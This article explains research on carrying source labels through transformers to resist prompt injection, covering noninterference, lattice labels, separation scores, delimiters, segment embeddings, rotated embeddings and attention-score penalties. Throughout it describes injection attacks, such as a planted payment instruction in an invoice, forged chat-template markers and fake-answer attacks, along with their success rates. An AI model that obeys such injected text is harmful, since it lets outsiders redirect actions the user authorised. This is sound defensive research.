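# Whether provenance labels can survive inside a transformer and constrain what it does

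## Source labels, attention and noninterference: what the question means

A provenance label is a tag on a piece of text that records where the text came from and how far an application trusts that source. Applications built on language models can supply these tags because they assemble the model's input from instructions by the operator who runs the service, messages from the user, web pages, files and tool results. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, processes all of this text in one stream and normally receives no tags. Researchers in machine learning and computer security want to know whether the network could carry the tags through its layers, so that text from an untrusted source could inform the output without controlling it.

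Suppose a user asks an assistant to read an invoice and pay it. The invoice names a supplier, an amount and a bank account, but near the bottom is an instruction to pay somebody else. The assistant can't ignore the invoice, because the amount appears nowhere else. But the authority to pay came from the user, and whoever wrote the extra instruction has none. If the assistant follows it, the instruction has worked as a prompt injection, which is text in an untrusted source that gets a model to follow its instructions instead of the user's.

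Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, describe an attacker who can put any text, however phrased or disguised, into an email, a web page, a document or a tool's output, but cannot touch the operator's instructions, the model's weights or the code that assigns labels. A model can also follow instructions in its data when nobody is attacking it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, set up a simulated email client on one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. Its instructions let it send email when the user asked and forbade it to act on requests found inside emails. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The user had asked only for a summary, but the client called the function that sends the reply.

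Other kinds of software have long had this problem. Zverev and colleagues point to databases, where developers learned to stop user input from running as commands, and to processors, which can mark a region of memory as data that must never execute. Both remedies require a place to record the difference between commands and data. An application that calls a language model has such a record. Zhang and colleagues note that the application can tell the operator's instructions from a retrieved document without judging their content, because it fetched them from different places. They sort tokens (words or pieces of words) into four "rings": 0 for the operator, 1 for the assistant's own earlier output, 2 for the user and 3 for external material. The user's "pay it" would fall in ring 2, and the whole invoice, including both the supplier's real account number and the injected line, would fall in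 ring 3.

The application then joins the parts into one sequence without the ring numbers. Most applications insert markers between the parts, such as tags around the data or a sentence asking the model not to obey anything in the data. But these markers are also text, so an attacker can write text that resembles them.

### What a decoder computes

Most chat models are decoder transformers, which take a sequence of tokens and return a probability for each possible next token. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the whole procedure, including training, in under 50 lines of pseudocode. With a few constants left out, it runs as follows.

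The model first turns each token into a vector. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$,

$$h_t = W_e[x_t] + W_p[t],$$

where $W_e$ holds one learned vector for every item in the vocabulary and $W_p$ one for every position. The result is the position's first hidden state, and each layer of the model will update it. The word "pay" gets the same vocabulary vector whether the user typed it or a stranger put it in the invoice.

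Each layer begins with attention. From every hidden state the model computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three learned matrices. The attention score of position $i$ for position $j$ measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_q h_i)\cdot(W_k h_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. A decoder must not look ahead, so the model sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one,

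$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \le i} e^{s_{iu}}},$$

and position $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} W_v h_j$.

Suppose the assistant is at the position where it will name the payee, and only three earlier tokens matter: one from the user's request with a score of 1, one from the supplier's line with a score of 2, and one from the injected line with a score of 3. Softmax gives them weights of 9%, 24% and 67%. Two thirds of what this position takes in comes from the injected line, only because its key matched the query best. Without the injected token, the other two would have had weights of 27% and 73%.

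Several such attention heads run side by side in each layer. The model combines their outputs and adds the result to the existing hidden state, a step known as the residual addition. Next comes a small feed-forward network, which takes the hidden state at one position, transforms it and adds the result back to that same position:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 h_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

where GELU is a fixed nonlinear function. The model repeats attention and feed-forward step layer after layer (GPT-3 has 96 layers), with a rescaling of each vector in between. At the end it multiplies the last position's hidden state by one more matrix and applies softmax again, which yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next one.

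Attention is the only one of these operations that combines vectors from different positions. Embedding, rescaling, the feed-forward network and the final multiplication each work on a single position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one because it can't move information between positions. So within one pass, the invoice can affect the payment only through attention. The only other route is outside the network, through the token appended to the input after each pass. Once the assistant has written a sentence about the invoice, that sentence is part of the input too.

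Neither the embedding nor the attention score takes source as an input. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) formally defines the embedding as a function of a token and a position, and the attention score as a function of two hidden vectors. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines both the same way. Zhang and colleagues call ordinary attention "purely content-addressed" and treat this as the root of the vulnerability.

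A hidden state can still contain information about source, if earlier layers have inferred it from the markers, layout or style of the text. But the standard design lacks a source signal that can't be faked within the text itself. Positional vectors are a precedent for adding such a signal. Without them, as Phuong and Hutter explain, a transformer would treat its input as an unordered bag of words, so designers added them to let the model use word order.

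### Noninterference

What would it mean for the invoice to have no say over the payment? Computer security has had an exact answer since Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference. They model a system as a machine with users. Users issue commands, commands change the machine's state, and each user sees some output. Take any sequence of commands $w$, and let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence after deleting every command that came from a group of users $G$. The group $G$ does not interfere with another group $G'$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$,

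$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(p_G(w)).$$

In words, $u$ sees what $u$ would have seen if $G$ had done nothing. Two runs that differ only in $G$'s commands therefore look identical to $u$, because deleting those commands leaves the same sequence. SRI, the research institute where the two worked, credits the idea with providing a formal basis for military systems that handle several levels of secrecy.

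The version with two runs carries over to language models. Write $M(T,U)$ for the model's output on trusted text $T$ and untrusted text $U$, and let $O$ pick out the part of the output that needs protection. Noninterference is then

$$O(M(T,U)) = O(M(T,U')) \quad \text{for all } T, U, U'.$$

Because models choose tokens at random, $M$ should stand for the probability distribution over outputs, so that the two distributions have to match.

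This condition is strict. It must hold for every possible invoice, and a change in even the sixth decimal place of a probability violates it. An assistant that ignored every word of the invoice could still violate it because of the invoice's length. A longer invoice moves all later tokens to new positions, which changes their positional vectors. In the model that *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* defines, the positional vectors also depend on the total length of the input.

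A standard decoder nevertheless satisfies one noninterference condition exactly. Phuong and Hutter observe that the attention output up to position $t$ depends only on the input up to position $t$, because the scores for later positions are minus infinity. If the user's request comes before the invoice, the hidden states over the request are the same whatever the invoice contains. The payment comes after the invoice, so it has no such protection.

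If $O$ covers everything the assistant produces, the amount paid cannot depend on the invoice, and the assistant is useless for the job. If $O$ covers only the payee, the amount can depend on the invoice, but the payee has to come from somewhere else, perhaps the user's own list of suppliers. Alternatively, the designers can allow an exception through endorsement, the security literature's term for a deliberate, controlled step that treats untrusted data as trusted for some purpose.

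Noninterference is also a condition on influence alone, so the equation doesn't distinguish influence that justifies a decision from influence that doesn't. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what AI agents do, that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The injected line, for example, can cause a payment without giving a good reason for one, whereas the amount printed on the invoice both influences the payment and justifies it.

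### Labels that combine

To build a system, a designer needs a local rule that gives the label each computed value should carry, rather than a comparison of pairs of complete runs. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) supplied one. It starts from a finite set of security classes and a relation specifying which class may flow into which. An operation called the join, written $\oplus$, combines classes. If a value is computed from inputs $a_1, \dots, a_n$, its class is the join of their classes, whatever the function was. The smallest example has two classes, confidential and unconfidential. Unconfidential data may flow into confidential storage but confidential data may not flow into unconfidential storage, so anything computed from both is confidential.

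Denning argues that the rules must have this shape to be consistent. A system could not sensibly allow the assignment $c := a + b$ while forbidding $c := a$, because setting $b$ to zero turns the first into the second. Arguments like this lead to a lattice, a structure in which any two classes have a least upper bound, which is their join. This is very useful in practice, because if each operation respects the flow relation, every sequence of operations does too.

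Denning also saw that data can leak through a choice. In the statement "if $a = 0$ then $b := 0$", with $b$ nonzero at the start, anyone who inspects $b$ afterwards learns whether $a$ was zero, even when the assignment never ran. She called this an implicit flow. An assistant that pays only overdue invoices produces one, because the payment order depends on the due date even though it may not mention it. Attention has its own kind of implicit flow. In the three-token example, the injected token cut the weight on the supplier's line from 73% to 24% by taking a share of the total, and would have done so even if its value vector had been zero.

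Denning's examples concern secrets, but the worry with the invoice is how far to trust its extra line. Labels that track trust are called integrity labels, and they reverse the permitted direction of flow. Secrecy labels let public data flow into secret files but stop secrets from flowing out, whereas integrity labels let trusted data flow anywhere but keep untrusted data out of anything that others rely on. This is the Biba model, which Ray (2018), in lecture notes on computer security from Colorado State University, draws beside the secrecy lattice as its mirror image. The join still yields the more restrictive class, which for integrity is the less trusted one, so a value computed from the user's request and the invoice counts as untrusted.

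One document can need both kinds of label. The supplier's bank details may be confidential, so the assistant shouldn't post them on a website, and they are also untrusted because an outsider supplied them. Ray warns that using a single label for both purposes imposes conflicting constraints, so that nothing can flow between classes, and recommends two independent labels.

Machines that carry labels with their data are an old idea. Denning describes the Data Mark Machine, a design by Fenton that attaches a tag to each storage location and another to the program counter, which tracks the program's current position. To catch implicit flows, the machine joins the class of the tested condition to the program counter's tag when it enters a branch. Before it executes an instruction, it checks the combined class against the destination and blocks the instruction if the flow is forbidden.

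Fenton's scheme works because an instruction has a few identifiable inputs. In a decoder, softmax gives a positive weight to every score that isn't minus infinity, so after one layer of attention each position that follows the invoice contains a share of it, however small. Under the same rule, the join makes all of those positions untrusted, and so the assistant's whole reply. Security researchers use the term taint tracking for this spreading of an untrusted label from inputs to everything computed from them. Here the resulting label is correct but useless, because a payment to the right supplier gets the same label as a payment to the stranger. Any proposal to keep labels inside a transformer has to avoid that outcome, either by stopping some of the mixing or by accepting a weaker guarantee than the join provides.

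### Readable, effective, guaranteed

The claim that a label "survives" inside a transformer can mean three separate things, and an experiment that establishes one may not settle the others.

The label may be readable in the hidden states. Researchers test for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to find out what information they contain. If a probe can identify from the vectors in layer 20 which tokens came from the invoice, the information has reached layer 20. But invoices don't read like user requests, so a probe may pick up on the wording rather than the label. A fair test runs the same words through the model under different labels.

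A probe can find a label in a model's hidden states even if the label has no effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues describe the sequence of hidden states at one position as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Each layer reads from certain directions of the hidden state vector and writes to others, and what it writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. In a large model the vector has thousands of dimensions, so a label could sit in directions that no later layer reads.

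Testing whether the label affects behaviour therefore requires a separate experiment. The cleanest one keeps every token fixed, changes only the labels and compares the outputs. The assistant might well act on the injected line when it is labelled as the user's, but when the line is labelled as external, the assistant should not act on it and should still find the amount. Zhang and colleagues stress that attaching a label does not by itself teach a model what the label implies about trust. Before training, a ring number is an arbitrary extra signal that might change the output, but there is no reason to expect the change to make the output safer.

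A guarantee holds for every input, so no number of successful tests can establish it. It has to follow from how the system works. For example, a decoder sets earlier tokens' attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones. A guarantee also doesn't require a label in the hidden states. An application could let one run of the model see only the user's request and choose the payee from that and a stored list of suppliers. The invoice then couldn't influence the choice of payee, even though a probe would find no label.

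Zhang and colleagues set their system a goal that falls between an effect and a guarantee. They require that external tokens, whatever their content, exert no "instruction-level influence" on the output, but they explicitly allow other influence. This is much closer than noninterference to what the user with the invoice wants, but it is also much harder to verify. Checking noninterference for a given pair of outputs only means testing whether they are equal, which anyone can do. Deciding whether an output reflects an instruction or a fact requires a judgement about meaning in each case, so in practice researchers measure behaviour instead.

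### Two measures of behaviour

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of injection attempts in which the model follows the injected instruction. If a tester gives an assistant 200 invoices, each with an injected instruction to pay a stranger, and the assistant pays the stranger six times, the rate is 3%. An assistant that never pays anyone scores 0%, so the rate means little without a measure of whether the assistant still does its job.

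Zverev and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on attacks. They treat a model as a function $g(s,d)$ of an instruction part $s$ and a data part $d$. They then take a short test instruction $x$, called the probe (unrelated to the linear probe), and measure how much the model's output changes when $x$ is in the data instead of the instructions. A model that only concatenates the two parts gives the same output for both placements, so it scores zero.

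Since nobody can compute the difference between two distributions over all possible texts, they use a stand-in. Each probe has a one-word answer that would hardly appear otherwise. In one item the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and after the passage comes a request to name a group of crows. If the reply contains "murder", the model has obeyed the probe. With $y^I_i$ for the reply when probe $i$ is in the instruction part, $y^D_i$ for the reply when it is in the data part and $w_i$ for the telltale word, the separation score, or SEP, is

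$$\text{SEP} = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } w_i \in y^I_i \text{ and } w_i \notin y^D_i}{\text{number of } i \text{ with } w_i \in y^I_i}.$$

The separation score (SEP) is the share of test instructions, or probes, that a model ignores in the data part, among those it follows in the instruction part. Suppose a model is given 100 probes and follows 80 in the instruction part, and 20 of those 80 in the data part too. Its SEP is 60/80, or 75%. Another model follows only 40 in the instruction part and 4 of those in the data part, which gives 36/40, or 90%. The second model separates better but follows fewer instructions, which is why SEP is reported alongside utility, the share of all probes followed in the instruction part. *ASIDE* (2025), a later paper on separating instructions from data through model architecture, uses the same 9,160 test items and adds a general benchmark of answer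 quality.

The scores in the original paper are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date, but they show how the measure behaves. Without special prompting, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility rose to 96.6%. With the same approach, Google's small Gemma-2B scored 92.4%, but its utility fell to 15.3% because it ignored most probes, whether they were in the instructions or the data. Even at 95.3%, GPT-4 obeyed a probe in the data on roughly 400 items after being explicitly told to treat the data as data.

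A model can have a high separation score and still allow a good deal of interference. If the question about crows shifted the sentiment verdict from "negative" to "neutral" without producing the word "murder", the item would count as a success under SEP, but the noninterference equation would fail. The probes are also harmless questions that nobody has tuned to get through. Attack success rates are closer to the threat, but they depend on which attacks the tester tried. A system with a true attack success rate of 1% would fairly often show zero successes in 200 independent attempts. That calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but a person who wants the invoice paid to a different account can study the defence and write a line that the tester never tried.

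## The case for marking each token's representation

The most direct place to put a provenance label is in the vector that represents each token. In a standard decoder, that vector does not depend on the token's source. *ASIDE* proposes giving the model an explicit signal, from the first layer onward, of which tokens are instructions and which are data. It argues that if each token's vector encodes its role from the first layer, ordinary training can teach the model to treat instructions in the data as material to process.

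Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, state the starting point formally. Suppose someone sees a single token's vector and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the trusted and untrusted vectors are as distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Instructions and data share much of their vocabulary, and each shared word has only one vector, so TV is below 1 and some error is unavoidable. At a distance of 0.6, the best guesser is wrong about one token in five. If "pay" has one vector as an instruction and another as data, the two distributions need not overlap, and the error at the first layer can fall to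 zero.

Readable labels are not a guarantee, though. Pant and colleagues also show that untrusted vectors enter the attention sums from which the model computes its decisions. They conclude that no mechanism that works purely inside such a shared pipeline can guarantee that an attacker's choice of encoding never changes a decision. Their theorem does not cover hard masks or decisions taken outside the model, but it does cover "soft segment markers". Every design in this section leaves the attention scores finite, so the injected line still has some influence on the payment, though the hope is that the model will no longer obey it.

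### Delimiters

The sparsest mark is a delimiter, a reserved token that the application inserts where one kind of text ends and another begins:

$$S_0,\ \text{instructions},\ S_1,\ \text{data}.$$

Each delimiter adds one vector to the vocabulary (4,096 numbers in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B), which has no meaning until training gives it one. StruQ, a defence that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2024, does this by supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on inputs paired with correct answers. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reuses StruQ's recipe and describes it. Half of the training examples that include data contain an instruction copied from another example, sometimes after a fake answer to the real task, and the correct answer ignores the copied instruction. SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, keeps the delimiters but trains the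 model on two answers to the same input, one to the user's task and one to an instruction planted in the data, making the first more likely relative to the second.

*LTBD* (2026), a recent variant, trains only four delimiter vectors and freezes every other weight in the model. These vectors mark where the trusted and untrusted regions begin and end.

Wu and colleagues raise two objections to delimiters. First, only a few tokens carry the signal, so it may weaken over a long input. For example, a line on page 40 of a contract is thousands of tokens away from the marker that labels it as data. Second, attackers may learn the markers and write them into their own text.

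The second objection applies widely. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded open models. A tokenizer is the program that turns text into token numbers. All 256 converted the written form of a marker into the real reserved token when it appeared inside a user's message. The setting developers usually recommend to prevent this still left 56.6% of them vulnerable, because it misses many of the markers around tool calls and reasoning. StruQ filters its delimiters out of untrusted text, but this also damages documents that legitimately contain them. Yang and colleagues propose a tokenizer that cannot produce a reserved token from message text.

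This fix stops only part of the attack, because text that looks like a marker also works. Averaged over five models, an injected instruction succeeded 62.5% of the time by itself, 93.0% after misspelled imitation markers and 99.9% after real ones. Real markers mattered much more when the operator had told the model to treat the user's message as data. Llama-3.1-8B then followed 4.1% of the plain injections and 98.3% of those with real markers. Making the reserved tokens unavailable lowered the rate from 98.3% to 50.0%.

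Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, isolated the effect of the reserved token. They gave models the same characters, encoded either as reserved tokens or as ordinary word pieces, and controlled for the extra tokens that the second encoding needs. On three of four model families, the ordinary encoding cut attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points in a test with poisoned tool results. The exception, Qwen3-8B, often identified the forged turn by reasoning about its text. The researchers traced the marker's authority to a single learned vector. On Llama-3.1, they restored the attack by substituting the vector of the nearest ordinary token. In every pair of models they compared, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly to the real marker than the base version did.

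These results are evidence against delimiters, but they support the broader idea of provenance labels. If one vector can largely decide whether a model treats the next sentence as an order, then training does attach authority to particular directions in the vector space. Delimiters are weak because an attacker can produce that vector by typing. The application can prevent this by marking every token after tokenization, because no string of characters can remove the mark.

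### A learned vector for each role

Wu and colleagues took their design from BERT, an older language model that adds a vector to each token to show which segment of the input it belongs to. Their version, Instructional Segment Embedding, has one vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. For a token $x_m$ with role $h_m$, the input to the first layer is

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m].$$

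The second table has one row per role, so four roles add $4 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}384$ parameters to an eight-billion-parameter Llama. Supervised fine-tuning trains this table along with all the other weights. In the invoice example, the model would add the same data vector to the supplier's name, the amount and every word of the injected line.

The tests appended an order to print the word "hacked" to the data in 208 tasks. Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned without any attacks in the training data, resisted 50.6% of the injections with delimiters and 66.4% with segment vectors. The largest gain, from 7.2% to 40.4%, was against an attack that fakes a finished answer before giving the new order. Answer quality hardly changed. When the training data did include attacks, the model already resisted 99.2% with delimiters, and segment vectors helped mainly when the injection appeared at both ends of the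 data, where it resisted 90.3% with segment vectors and 82.9% with delimiters.

In an experiment without attackers, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a model's training text with plausible but wrong words (*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*). Excluding those words as prediction targets did not reduce the damage, because the model still learned from them as context. Flagging the same positions in the input undid about 40% of the damage. So a model can learn to rely less on flagged tokens, but even perfectly accurate flags left more than half of the damage.

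### Rotating the data

A segment vector shifts the embedding of every data token by the same amount in the same direction. ASIDE instead rotates the data tokens' embeddings, which reuses the vectors the model has already learned. Learning a second, independent vector for every token when it appears as data would double the embedding table, adding 410 million parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 and vectors of 4,096 numbers. It would also require a lot of training text with a role marked for each token, which ordinary web text doesn't have.

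The rule for a token $x$ is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} E[x] & \text{if } x \text{ is part of the instructions,} \\ R\,E[x] & \text{if } x \text{ is part of the data,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ splits the vector into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, \dots) \mapsto (-v_2, v_1, -v_4, v_3, \dots).$$

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). The dot product of the two is $-3 + 3 = 0$, and the same cancellation happens in every pair. Each word's data vector is therefore at right angles to its instruction vector and has the same length. Rotation also preserves the angles between data tokens, so "invoice" and "bill" stay as close as they were, and the learned relationships between words are kept.

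The matrix is fixed, so the method adds no parameters, and the computation only swaps coordinates and changes signs. The model still needs fine-tuning, because its other weights were trained without rotated vectors. *ASIDE* reports testing eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3-8B, and separation peaked at 90 degrees and fell on both sides. This makes geometric sense, since a 180-degree rotation only reverses each vector and leaves it on the same line.

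The application assigns the roles before the text reaches the model, so an attacker can't avoid the rotation. If someone writes a delimiter into an email and the tokenizer converts it to the real reserved token, ASIDE rotates that token's vector too. Since Zhan and colleagues found that a marker's authority depends mostly on its exact vector, a forged marker should lose much of that authority.

### Why an added vector may fade

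All the marks so far enter at the bottom of the network. Each later layer adds its own output to the hidden state, which usually grows as a result. Before each attention or feed-forward step, most current models also rescale the state to a standard length. Leaving out some learned factors, the usual operation, RMSNorm, is

$$\text{norm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm, or length, of $h$. What matters to the next step is therefore the size of the mark relative to the whole state.

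Suppose the data label is an offset of norm 1, and the hidden state has norm 2 at the first layer and norm 30 at a much later one. The offset is still present at the later layer, but it has gone from half the length of the state to a thirtieth, so after rescaling it is 15 times weaker. Suppose an attention head at the first layer uses the offset to lower the scores of data tokens by 3, which divides their weight, relative to other tokens, by $e^3$, or about 20. A head with the same matrices at the later layer would lower the scores by only 0.2 and divide the weight by about 1.2.

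This calculation describes a tendency, and training can work against it. A later layer can learn larger weights for the direction of the offset, or an early layer can read the label and write a stronger version of it back into the state. The difference created by a rotation would also shrink by a factor of 15, but it starts nearly three times as large. If a token's vector has norm 2, its rotated instruction and data versions are $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ apart, compared with 1 for the offset. *ASIDE* compared both kinds of model with an ordinary one and found that the rotated model's hidden states stayed further from the ordinary model's than the offset model's did.

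Zhang and colleagues identify a related problem at the input of their provenance-aware model, which adds a vector for each of its four rings. Token vectors can grow during fine-tuning, so the ring vector makes up a shrinking share of the sum before the first rescaling. To counter this, they multiply the ring vector by a learned number that starts at 0.1 and can rise during training. Their model also adds learned numbers to the attention scores. When they set those to zero in the finished Llama-3-8B model but kept the ring vectors, attack success on their main test rose from 0.7% to 72.0%. The ring vectors alone therefore gave that model little protection, but training with both mechanisms in place had put little pressure on it to rely on the weaker one.

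### A fresh mark at every layer

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, respond to the same worry by supplying the label again at each layer. Their method, AIR, gives layer $j$ its own small table $S_j$ with one vector for each privilege level. If $x$ is the hidden state of a token with privilege level $k$ as it enters layer $j$, the layer works with

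$$x' = x + S_j[k].$$

One more table follows the last layer. With three levels (instructions, data and the model's response), Llama-3.1-8B needs $(32 + 1) \times 3 \times 4{,}096$ extra parameters, or about 0.4 million, which is 0.005% of its total. Kariyappa and Suh compare this design with how transformers have handled word order. Early transformers added position information only at the input, whereas many later ones apply it in the attention computation of every layer.

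Separate tables let each layer learn a vector of a suitable size and direction, but the vectors' initial size still matters. By default, Kariyappa and Suh drew each initial number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. In 4,096 dimensions, such a vector has a norm of about $0.02 \times 64 \approx 1.3$. This worked on two Llama models but gave poor robustness on Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have much larger norms. Raising the standard deviation to 0.1 improved the defence. As in the fading calculation, a mark can be too small relative to the hidden state, even when every layer renews it.

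AIR's training has two stages. The first is ordinary instruction tuning on about 52,000 examples. The second trains on examples containing planted instructions, using either supervised fine-tuning, as in StruQ, or preference training, as in SecAlign. Kariyappa and Suh also trained models with delimiters and with segment vectors in the same two stages, so their comparison is a fair test of the marks themselves.

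The models differed little on fixed, handwritten attacks. Those with any of the three marks obeyed at most 1% of the injections, and those with neither marks nor adversarial training obeyed at most 3.8%. They differed more on attacks optimised against each model, where AIR did best. AIR also had the highest separation scores, and it kept its utility with preference training. With supervised fine-tuning, it sometimes followed fewer legitimate instructions than a model without the defence.

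### What the rotation gained

ASIDE's training data contained no attacks, so its results help isolate the effect of the mark. The researchers fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on 51,800 ordinary tasks, each a single request and answer. They trained three versions of each model, one with rotation, one with segment vectors, and one with delimiters and a prompt explaining which part was data. The gains below are therefore measured against a model that already had boundary markers.

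Rotation raised the separation score (SEP) on all six models, with gains ranging from 12.3 points on Llama 2 7B (from 68.7% to 81.0%) to 44.1 points on Mistral 7B. Segment vectors did not consistently improve it. On Qwen3-8B, they scored 34.7%, compared with 45.3% for the delimiter version and 71.4% for rotation.

Mistral showed the largest gain in separation, but its result is the least secure. With rotation, it followed 25.3% of the test instructions when they were in the instruction part, down from 45.0% without rotation. SEP scores separation only on the instructions a model followed there, so Mistral's score is based on about 2,300 of the 9,160 items, compared with about 4,100 without rotation. *ASIDE* attributes the drop to a brittle measure of utility, and Mistral's score on a general test of answer quality rose slightly. Qwen3-8B is better evidence, because its separation improved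 by 26.1 points while the share of instructions it followed rose from 58.9% to 66.3%.

Two ordinary injection benchmarks tell a similar but more uneven story. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, web pages, tables and code. Structured Query is the "hacked" test that Wu and colleagues used. These are the average attack success rates over the six models:

| Benchmark | Delimiters and prompt | Segment vectors | Rotation |
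|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Structured Query, injection at the end | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Structured Query, injection at both ends | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

Segment vectors barely beat delimiters on BIPIA and did slightly worse on Structured Query. This is hard to reconcile with the gain of nearly 16 points that Wu and colleagues reported. Both experiments tested Llama 2 13B with the injection at the end, but in the retest, resistance rose only from 54.7% to 55.8%. The versions of the training data differed, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but a benefit that depends so heavily on the training set-up is weak support for the design.

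Rotation lowered the average attack success rate in all four rows, most convincingly on BIPIA's text tasks, where every model improved. The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from two models, Qwen3 and Mistral, and Qwen3's figures varied widely between training runs. The other four models averaged about 50% with delimiters and 49% with rotation. In separate tests where the user was the attacker, rotation cut the success rate by about nine points on two benchmarks, by under three on a third and not at all on the fourth.

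There is direct evidence that the rotation itself was responsible. When the researchers gave an injected instruction its unrotated vectors and changed nothing else, the model obeyed it almost twice as often. But even with the rotation, a model still obeyed more than a quarter of the injections at the end of a Structured Query task. Its training included no examples of instructions in the data that it should ignore, so it had to learn what the rotation meant from ordinary tasks.

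A larger difference between these experiments and the assistant that pays invoices is that the experiments use single exchanges. An assistant that works in several steps reads a document, writes something about it, calls a tool and reads the result. ASIDE has two roles, instruction and data, and it is unclear which applies to a sentence that the assistant itself wrote after reading the invoice.

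## The case for putting the label into the attention scores

A mark in a token's vector gives the model information about the token's source, but the model still has to learn during training to act on it. Adding a penalty to the attention scores of untrusted tokens directly reduces how much every other position takes in from them.

Adding a number $b$ to a token's attention score multiplies the token's weight before normalisation by $e^b$. This effect doesn't fade in later layers, as an offset added at the input can, because the model adds $b$ in every layer after rescaling the hidden state and computing the score. A $b$ of −3 therefore divides the weight before normalisation by about 20 in both layer 1 and layer 80.

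### Attention steering

Researchers have added terms to attention scores to make models follow instructions more reliably. PASTA tests attention heads on examples, then lowers the scores in selected heads for everything outside the instruction. SpotLight raises the instruction's scores in all heads whenever its share of attention falls below a target. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method, InstABoost, which requires no training and adds one constant $B$ to the instruction's scores in every head and layer.

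They also analyse what the constant achieves, using a simplified model in which each layer applies if-then rules. Suppose that at some step $m$ rules from the instruction apply, along with $k$ rules from the rest of the text. Boosting multiplies the strength that the other text needs to override the instruction by roughly

$$\frac{m e^{B} + k}{m + k}.$$

With $B = 3$, one instruction rule and nine competing rules, this comes to 2.9. It can never exceed $e^B$, about 20 here, so the boost makes an override harder but does not rule it out. Guardieiro and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on logic problems, which they attacked with a suffix that disrupts its reasoning. For two of the three kinds of failure they studied, a larger $B$ meant the attacker had to repeat the suffix more times.

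The same analysis predicts that if $B$ is too large, the rest of the text gets so little weight that the model misses details it needs. The small network's accuracy on clean problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B = 2.5$, but those problems were much simpler than reading an invoice.

### One table for the whole model

InstABoost has only two categories, the instruction and everything else. With provenance labels, the term can depend on both the source of the text being read and the source of the position reading it. Zhang and colleagues build this into their Provenance-Aware Transformer. Each token has one of their four ring numbers, from 0 for the operator to 3 for untrusted external text, and ring 2 can hold other permitted content as well as the user's messages. In addition to the ring vectors at the input, the model adds a term to every attention score:

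$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i,\,r_j}.$$

$B$ is a four-by-four table. The row is the ring of the position that reads, and the column is the ring of the token it reads from. All layers and heads share the same 16 numbers. When training against injections starts, 14 of them are zero. The other two, for the assistant reading external text and for the user's text reading external text, are both a large negative number, $-\delta$. Training can then change any entry. Zhang and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a setting to tune and don't publish its value.

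The assistant's entry limits the invoice's direct influence on the payment. The invoice could also influence the payment through the user's message, and the user's entry limits this. Without that entry, if part of the user's message came after the invoice, its hidden states could absorb the invoice's content, and the assistant would then attend to them without penalty. The operator's instructions need no such entry because they come before all external text, and a decoder cannot attend to later tokens. External tokens can attend to anything, because this affects the output only if a later position attends to them.

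Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples of chat, multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and code, with ring numbers attached. Two extra terms in the training objective push the operator's and user's ring vectors towards a right angle and make the operator's vector longer than the user's. Neither term applies to the vector for external text.

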